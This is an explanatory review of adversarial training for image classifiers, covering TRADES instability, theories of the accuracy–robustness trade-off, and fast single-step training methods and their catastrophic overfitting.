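The batch normalisation setting mainly affects clean accuracy. Across six architectures, using stored averages while computing the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4 points. If a comparison of two losses also changes this setting, a better trade-off could easily come from the setting rather than the loss.

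Batch size can be misleading in a similar way. On the wide network, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Increasing the learning rate in the same proportion brought accuracy back up to 55.5%.

With their default settings, Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained network reached 86.1% clean accuracy and 52.2% under AutoAttack. The 2017 model, which has the same depth and width and used the same loss, scored 44.0% under AutoAttack, so better training added about eight points. The released TRADES model scored 53.1%, less than one point above Pang and colleagues' network.

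But that model had the weaker weight decay, so Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings. It then achieved the best AutoAttack result published until then for CIFAR-10 without additional data. Early stopping had made PGD training look equal to TRADES partly because TRADES had not yet been given the other improvements.

Their experiments also show why the choice of attack matters when the differences are this small. One popular trick is to stop the training attack as soon as it has fooled the network, or a few steps later. In one version tested on ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

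### TRADES runs that only look robust

The penalty in TRADES resembles logit pairing, which had produced misleading gradients in 2018. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, tested whether TRADES can do the same. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 many times with a budget of 8/255, changing only the random seed between runs. Two runs with β = 3 ended very differently:

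| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The second network is about half as robust as the first, but someone who tested only with PGD would choose it because it is more accurate on both clean images and images attacked with PGD. Square Attack was far more effective against it than PGD was, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

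Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, this many of ten runs were unstable:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also helped. With batches of 128 and β = 3, it reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero, but at β = 1 all ten runs remained unstable.

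The instability depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none at β = 3 or β = 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3, but none at β = 6. These experiments kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues reduced it during training, as is usual, the CIFAR-100 runs with β = 3 became stable. The three with β = 1 remained unstable, and their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

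None of this undermines the main 2019 result. The released TRADES model was trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, a setting where instability is rare, and Square Attack was less effective against it than every gradient attack in AutoAttack. The finding matters more for later papers that use TRADES as a baseline on datasets with many classes, because an unstable baseline looks too strong under PGD and too weak under AutoAttack.

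To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues measured whether the attack had converged. Suppose that the attack ends at x′, where the gradient of the loss is g. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

This is how much further the loss could rise within the ball if it were linear around x′. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, the budget is 0.03, and the attack has raised the pixel by the full 0.03. If the gradient there is 2, the FOSC is 0.06 − 0.06 = 0, so the attack has gone as far as it can. If the gradient is −2, the FOSC is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, because the attack has ended at the wrong edge of the ball and the gradient points toward the opposite edge.

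In unstable runs, the FOSC rose sharply at some point during training while accuracy under PGD barely changed. Plots of the loss around an image also became jagged. At about the same time, the gap between accuracy on clean training images and on attacked ones shrank, and in some epochs the network did better on the attacked images. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2016 with single-step training. Li and colleagues think the network overfits to the TRADES attack, which compares two predictions and doesn't use the true label. In the run they examined most closely, the weight gradient of the KL penalty spiked as the instability began, while that of the clean loss stayed fairly steady.

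Some runs recovered by themselves. After what seems to have been an unusually difficult batch, the weights moved a long way, clean training accuracy dipped, and the FOSC fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues turned this into a remedy. Whenever the FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next one. They also refuse to select any checkpoint with a high FOSC. Here are the average results on CIFAR-100, with the same seeds in the last two rows:

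| Runs | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Unstable | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

The remedy removes the false appearance of robustness and restores the actual robustness that the unstable runs had lost. It adds very little computation, because the validation attack already computes the gradient used in the FOSC. A larger β or larger batches would also avoid most of the problem, but β changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy, so people can't always choose it for stability.

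### Both methods in one code base

A recent comparison comes from Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*. They were mainly interested in a method of their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour either PGD training or TRADES. They ran both in the same code on three datasets and two networks, chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD, and averaged three runs:

| Dataset and network | PGD training, clean | TRADES, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
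|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 79.7% | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 87.5% | 85.4% | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% | 55.4% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 60.0% | 59.5% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 46.8% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide network | 47.8% | 51.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES has about 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than PGD training on both networks, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower on ResNet-18 and 2.1 points lower on the wide network. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values each kind of accuracy. The gain in robustness is small for the clean accuracy lost, compared with the first part of the 2019 sweep, where a small loss of clean accuracy brought a large gain in robustness.

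On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, TRADES has lower clean and robust accuracy than PGD training. The gap in robust accuracy is only half a point, but that is more than twice the variation Wang and colleagues report between runs. On Tiny ImageNet with the same network, TRADES loses about as much robust accuracy as it gains in clean accuracy. TRADES does best on the wide network, where it is 3.3 points more accurate on clean images and equally robust.

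The ranking again depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, TRADES leads by 0.3 points under ten-step PGD, but PGD training leads by 0.5 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES leads under both attacks, but its lead on the wide network shrinks from 1.3 points under ten-step PGD to 0.9 under AutoAttack.

MART, which focuses on misclassified images, lost more of its advantage. In 2020, it had led TRADES by two to three points on a wide CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues measured a lead of 1.3 points under ten-step PGD, but under AutoAttack MART was one point behind TRADES and level with PGD training.

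## Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. TRADES treats such a loss as necessary for robustness and lets the user choose how much to accept. If the images themselves make accuracy and robustness conflict, as in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, more data and better methods can't remove the loss. They could if the cause is a small training set or a poor training method. Theorists have built artificial problems in which the data themselves cause the loss and others in which the sample size does. For photographs, the evidence points more towards sample size and method, but nobody has removed the loss yet.

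### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the data causes the loss is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In its artificial problem, half the inputs are labeled +1 and half −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features is a small number η times the label, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

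Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η is 0.03. Each one matches the label's sign only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and it predicts the label more accurately on clean data than the reliable feature does.

An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. Their average is then about 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

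No classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy here. Some inputs have a reliable feature of +1 but weak features around −0.03. Without an attack, 5% of the inputs labelled −1 look like this, because their reliable feature is misleading. After the attack, 95% of the inputs labelled +1 do too. A classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can answer "+1" on at most a fifth of these inputs, because errors on a fifth of the 5% account for its entire 1% error rate. It therefore withstands the attack on at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of inputs. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. In general, if the clean error is δ and the reliable feature is right with probability p, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

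The limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution, so more training data would not help. A robust classifier cannot rely on the weak features, so it loses the accuracy they provide.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. An ordinary classifier restricted to the strongly related pixels was also fairly robust, but using more pixels raised its clean accuracy and made it less robust.

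With few MNIST training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had reported in 2014. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. This fits the theory, because an ordinary network needs many images before it can use weak features well.

### Patterns that people do not see

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, calls a feature non-robust if it helps predict the label of an unaltered image but an attacker can destroy or reverse its link to the label with a small change to the image.

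"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10. The researchers altered each training image slightly, by a straight-line distance of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They made that class the image's new label, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

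In a harsher version, every image got the label of the next class in the list. The visible content consistently pointed to a wrong label, so a network that learned from it would score below chance on the test. The network scored 43.7%, so the small alterations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images and help to predict their class.

A second experiment went in the opposite direction. Starting from an unrelated image, Ilyas and colleagues changed the pixels until an adversarially trained network had almost the same internal response as to a given training image. They then trained a network in the ordinary way on a whole set of such images:

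| Training | Clean | Robust, distance 0.25 | Robust, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Removing features that the robust network ignores produced some robustness without adversarial training, but it also lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

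Two replies narrow the claim. Gabriel Goh found that visible features had leaked into the new labels in the random version, and that a network could get a small part of its accuracy from them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful about the classes, so not all adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns.

The experiments give a better explanation of why ordinary training produces vulnerable networks than of why robust networks lose accuracy. A network may use non-robust features even if it could be just as accurate without them. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a case, an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces one that is accurate but fragile.

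### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images do not force a trade-off. If a cat image and a dog image can both be altered slightly to produce the same image, no classifier can be right about both. This is possible only if the two originals are within twice the largest change the attacker is allowed, so they measured the smallest distances between images of different classes, with distance defined as the largest difference in any pixel.

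| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The distances exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The budgets for MNIST and ImageNet are smaller than the usual 0.3 and 0.016, but the distances are also more than twice those usual values.

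When classes are this far apart, a robust and accurate classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Suppose any two CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. After an attack with a budget of 0.031, an image is within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.181 from any image of another class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

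However, learning this classifier requires every possible image of each class, and a learner has only the training images. Even given the results in the table, a new photograph of a dog may be closer to some training image of a cat than to any training image of a dog.

Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole distribution. But they conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic, and they dismiss the construction of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. The measurements are too weak to support this. One very different pixel is enough to make the distance between two images large, and inputs with thousands of features almost always differ a lot in at least one. If 50,000 inputs are drawn from the construction with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels will almost certainly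 differ by more than 4 in some feature, while twice the budget is only 0.12. This sample would pass the test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this construction can have at most 19% robust accuracy on new inputs.

Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, since perturbations within the budget rarely change how people classify an image. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. So human vision may not show that a robust classifier can match the best clean accuracy.

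Yang and colleagues also showed that a standard network is large enough to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the CIFAR-10 test images. They gave a wide network those images during training, and it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This doesn't show that a network can do as well on new images.

A network trained with PGD classified 99.8% of the clean training images correctly, and about 93.5% of them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Since both accuracies were high on the training images, the severe conflict between them on new images points to a failure to generalise.

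Dropout reduced that failure somewhat. On SVHN's house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points but clean accuracy by only 0.2. These results come from single runs without weight decay. Weight decay was the setting that mattered most in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, so dropout may have partly made up for its absence.

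### Robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem in which a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but only with enough training examples. The problem has two classes whose typical inputs are negatives of each other, and each example is the typical input of its class plus Gaussian noise.

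Suppose there are 10,000 features, the typical values are all 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With a budget of 0.5, this gives:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
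| 9 | over 99.9% | about 99% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On a clean input, the 10,000 errors in the weights largely cancel, and the typical score is about 10,000 in the right direction. The attacker chooses the direction of every change, so the effects add up and shift the score by about 20,000. Averaging 25 examples removes most of the noise and reduces the shift to about 5,800.

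Schmidt and colleagues proved that one training example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, while robust accuracy above about one half requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε² times the square root of the number of features. This minimum applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses.

The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly 1 or −1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for a classifier that rounds first. A fixed layer of thresholds greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

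This explains why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but not why clean accuracy falls, since the classifier in the table is accurate on clean inputs from the start.

### How correctly labelled examples can do harm

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues showed that, in linear regression, adding altered inputs to the training data can raise the error on clean inputs even if every label is correct and the model can represent the true rule perfectly.

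For example, suppose the correct output is 4x₁ and a second feature, x₂, has no effect. On typical inputs, x₂ has a variance of 1 and x₁ a variance of only 0.01. The training data so far don't constrain either weight, and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Its mean squared error on typical inputs is 4² × 0.01 = 0.16.

If we add an altered input with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the correct output, 4, the smallest weights that fit are 2 and 2. The weight on x₁ is now closer to correct, but the weight on x₂ is wrong. Because x₂ varies far more than x₁ on typical inputs, the error rises to 2² × 0.01 + 2² × 1 = 4.04, about 25 times its earlier value. With enough labelled examples, the learner would give the irrelevant x₂ a weight of 0, and the harm would disappear.

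Unlabelled inputs can do the same job. Robust self-training has three steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets with a loss on the clean inputs and a loss on their attacked versions.

In the example, the first model predicts 0 for every unlabelled input. These inputs vary mostly in x₂, so matching the predictions keeps the weight on x₂ close to 0. The weights that fit the altered input while staying as close as possible to the first model's predictions are 3.96 and 0.04. The error falls from the original 0.16 to 0.0016.

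Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. They also found that robust self-training improved both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarial training for neural networks on CIFAR-10, though there is no such proof for that case.

Unlabelled data also help in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a classifier trained on one labelled example is accurate enough to label the rest. Wang and colleagues, who ran PGD training and TRADES in one code base in 2026, proved that the gap in this model closes when the number of unlabelled examples is proportional to the square root of the number of features.

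The additional data seem to matter more than the loss. When Yang and colleagues used the robust self-training loss on labelled CIFAR-10 images alone, the network reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 41.8% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% for PGD training. Suitable additional images are not always available, and later work often generates them.

### Two recent methods without extra data

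Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still call the trade-off persistent. Two other recent methods claim a better balance than TRADES on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | New method, clean | New method, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, ResNet-18 | 87.9% | 40.3% | 89.1% | 46.1% |
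| Generalist, wide network | 87.2% | 49.8% | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| RAAT, ResNet-18 | 79.7% | 47.6% | 83.7% | 47.9% |
| RAAT, wide network | 85.4% | 51.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents Generalist, a method that trains two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on PGD images, so that each can have its own learning rate and weight decay. A third copy, which becomes the final model, keeps a running average of both sets of weights. Late in training, the method regularly copies this average back into the first two.

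The comparison overstates Generalist's improvement because the TRADES baseline uses β = 1, which favours clean accuracy, instead of the usual 6. The released TRADES model with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy on a similar wide network. Generalist's clean accuracy is six points higher than that at almost the same robustness, which is still a large improvement.

Some of Generalist's gain may come from averaging the weights during training. In figures that the RAAT paper collects, PGD training with averaged weights reaches 83.5% clean accuracy and 49.9% under AutoAttack on a variant of ResNet-18. That AutoAttack score is about three points higher than the paper's own result for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD but without averaging. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, Generalist beat PGD training by only 1.5 points on clean images and 0.9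 under AutoAttack.

The 2026 comparison of PGD training and TRADES was meant to test RAAT (robust alignment adversarial training). RAAT uses weaker attacks on training images near the decision boundary. It also blends the attacked versions of two random crops or flips of an image, and trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to its predictions for the two clean versions, mixed in the same proportion. RAAT has two to four points more clean accuracy than TRADES at about the same robustness. On the wide network, it has the same clean accuracy as PGD training and is 0.8 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

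The experiment that led to RAAT is more informative about the cause of the loss. Wang and colleagues picked out the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack with a tenth of the full budget could push across the decision boundary. Using only that smaller budget to attack these images during training raised clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The same reduction on the remaining images greatly weakened robustness. PGD training attacks every image at full strength, so it lost some clean accuracy on the images near the boundary and gained almost no robustness from attacking them that strongly.

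## Can single-step training be made to work after all?

Training the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 with PGD took almost four days. Single-step training is several times as fast, and since 2019 researchers have looked for versions of it that give real robustness. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the best versions now come within about half a percentage point of PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack, and they train in well under half the time. But the robustness can still disappear partway through training, and researchers disagree about why.

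### "Free" adversarial training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues used each backward pass of the attack to update the weights as well. Their method, "free" adversarial training, takes a batch of images and repeats these operations m times:

1. Compute the gradients for the pixels and for the weights at the current altered images.
2. Move each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the result to the ball.
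3. Update the weights.

The next batch starts from the perturbation left over from the last one. The method trains on each batch m times but makes only 1/m as many passes through the training set, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. With m = 8, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained in 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training takes. It reached 46.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for the PGD-trained network of 2017.

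### A random start anywhere in the ball

A perturbation left over from other images is an odd place to start an attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter, who also described robust overfitting, suspected in *Fast is better than free* that any start away from the clean image would do. Their method goes back to FGSM and adds a random start:

x₁ = x + η, with each entry of η drawn evenly between −ε and ε

x′ = Π(x₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x₁, y)))

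The weight update then uses x′ with the true label. The best step size was α = 1.25ε, or 10 on the 0 to 255 scale when ε is 8. One pass through the training set takes about as long as two passes of ordinary training.

In the randomised attack that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on without success in 2017, both steps were exactly ε/2, so each pixel ended either where it began or at the edge of its range. Wong, Rice and Kolter tested each difference on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds:

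| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the budget, up or down | ε/2 | 34.6% | 36.1 points |
| Half the budget, up or down | ε | 26.5% | 32.5 points |
| Anywhere in the ball | ε/2 | 72.9% | 10.4 points |
| Anywhere in the ball | ε | 86.2% | 0.8 points |

The large deviations in the first two rows mean that some runs produced a fairly robust network and others failed completely.

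On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
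| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new method is as effective as PGD training. That is true when it is compared with the 45.8% published for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training scores 4.6 points higher in this table, where both methods use the same network and training shortcuts.

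The shortcuts also account for most of the speed-up over the 2017 code. One was a learning rate that rises from zero to a maximum and then falls, which cuts the number of epochs from hundreds to tens. The other was half-precision arithmetic. Reaching 45% robust accuracy took 4,966 minutes with the 2017 code and its wider network. With the shortcuts and the smaller network, PGD training took 17.5 minutes and the single-step method took 6.3, so the single step itself made training 2.8 times faster.

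An exact check confirmed that the single-step method's robustness on a small MNIST network was real and not an effect of gradient masking. At a budget of 0.1, the true robust accuracy was 96.8% with the single-step method and 96.7% with PGD training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the single-step method kept 30.2% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training, compared with 31.1% after 52 hours of free training. On clean images, it was five points less accurate than free training.

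### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the CIFAR-10 table are cases of what Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting. A reasonably robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, while its error under FGSM keeps falling. Unlike robust overfitting, the collapse affects the training images too. It can result from too large a step, a start at the clean image, an unsuitable learning rate or too many epochs.

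The collapse is easy to catch because it is abrupt. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one batch of training images with five steps of PGD and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped. This raised accuracy under attack from zero to 38.9% and 40.4% in the two runs that had collapsed, but clean accuracy was only about 71% because training had ended early.

"Fast is better than free" suggests that FGSM training collapses because its perturbations vary too little. FGSM from the clean image moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network may become robust only to changes of that size. In line with this, PGD attacks on collapsed networks changed many pixels by intermediate amounts, while attacks on healthy networks mostly pushed pixels to the limit of the allowed change.

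### Shorter steps and aligned gradients

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested the variety explanation by removing variety from PGD training. After ten attack steps, they pushed every pixel to one end of its allowed range. The resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 50.6% under PGD, compared with 50.5% for one trained with normal PGD. So intermediate values are not necessary for robustness, at least when a multi-step attack determines which end each pixel takes.

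They also found that the random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Take a budget of 8 and a step of 10. A pixel that starts at +6 and moves up stops at the limit of 8, but one that starts at −6 only reaches 4. The average squared change per pixel is

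ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With a random start and α = 1.25ε, the mean squared change per pixel is 0.79ε², so the typical change is about 7.1 instead of 8. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the gradient predicts the loss more accurately for smaller changes. If the smaller change is what helps, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do as well as the random start. Its accuracy against PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8, all with early stopping.

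To follow the loss surface during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In one run of FGSM training, the following happened around epoch 23, within a single epoch:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
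| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |

Even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in this way. One of its filters had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The paper could not identify such a filter in a deep network.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

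λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Here are its results on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, under 50-step PGD:

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation budgets, but minimising its penalty means differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. Two-step PGD needs three gradients per image, one more than FGSM. It is therefore the better choice at the usual budget, and GradAlign is worth the extra computation only at larger budgets, where some two-step runs collapse. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, GradAlign still trailed ten-step PGD at 8/255, with 42.1% against 52.1%.

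### N-FGSM and a loss that bounds the attack

In 2022, Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which avoids the second derivative. According to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), it adds stronger noise than the 2020 method and skips the clipping afterwards, so its training images can lie outside the ball.

Shorter perturbations can't be the only thing that prevents the collapse, because N-FGSM is more stable than the 2020 random-start method despite making longer ones. Assuming that the noise and the gradient's sign are unrelated, an unclipped step of ε would bring the typical pixel change to about 1.15ε, more than in plain FGSM, even if the noise stayed within the budget. Yet when Pan and Yao (2026) ran both methods with three seeds on CIFAR-10 in *FastAT Benchmark*, N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, against 5.3 for the random-start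 method.

Other researchers keep the single-step attack and change the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the cross-entropy on the attacked image with

L(f(x)) + (f(x′) − f(x)) · ∇L(f(x)) + ¼ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂²

where f(x) is the list of class scores and the gradient is with respect to those scores. Because cross-entropy curves only so much as the scores change, this sum is never below the true loss at x′. If an attack moves the scores of a two-class image from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), with the first class correct, the terms are 0.31, 0.54 and 1.00. They add up to 1.85, while the true loss is 1.31. The result looks like TRADES, with a clean loss and a penalty for change, but it also bounds the PGD training loss for the same attacked image. You and Lee report that it makes existing single-step methods more robust. It does not bound the loss at images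 the attack fails to find.

### A hidden trigger, or weights that drift?

Two 2026 papers offer new explanations of the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it to a backdoor. They propose that the single-step perturbations for images of one class come to share a faint pattern, and that the network learns to recognise the class from this pattern instead of the picture. If so, the collapse would be related to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016.

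In their main experiment, they tried to remove the pattern. During training, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a penalty that pushed each new perturbation away from its class average. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, where training from a random start normally collapses. At the end of training, AutoAttack accuracy was 14.8% with the penalty and 0.0% without it.

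The penalty works, but so do others that have nothing to do with class patterns. Zhao and colleagues themselves prevent the collapse with a penalty on unusually large weights. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, which is not what a shared trigger would suggest. A second parallel with backdoors is that a collapsed network recovered after one epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, although the collapse tended to come back. (GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at this budget, so its success in 2020 seems to depend on the training settings.)

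The other account attributes catastrophic overfitting to drift in the weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM examples and saved two copies every 100 batches, one with the current weights and one with a running average of past weights. Between two successive saves, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% under PGD throughout.

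Pan then evaluated weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at every point. For pairs saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. If the loss is nearly flat in this direction, its gradient does little to move the weights back.

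How flat the loss is depends on the scale. Pan's training used heavy label smoothing, with a target probability of 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the nine others. Cross-entropy against such a target can't fall below 1.44, and guessing all ten classes equally gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those two values.

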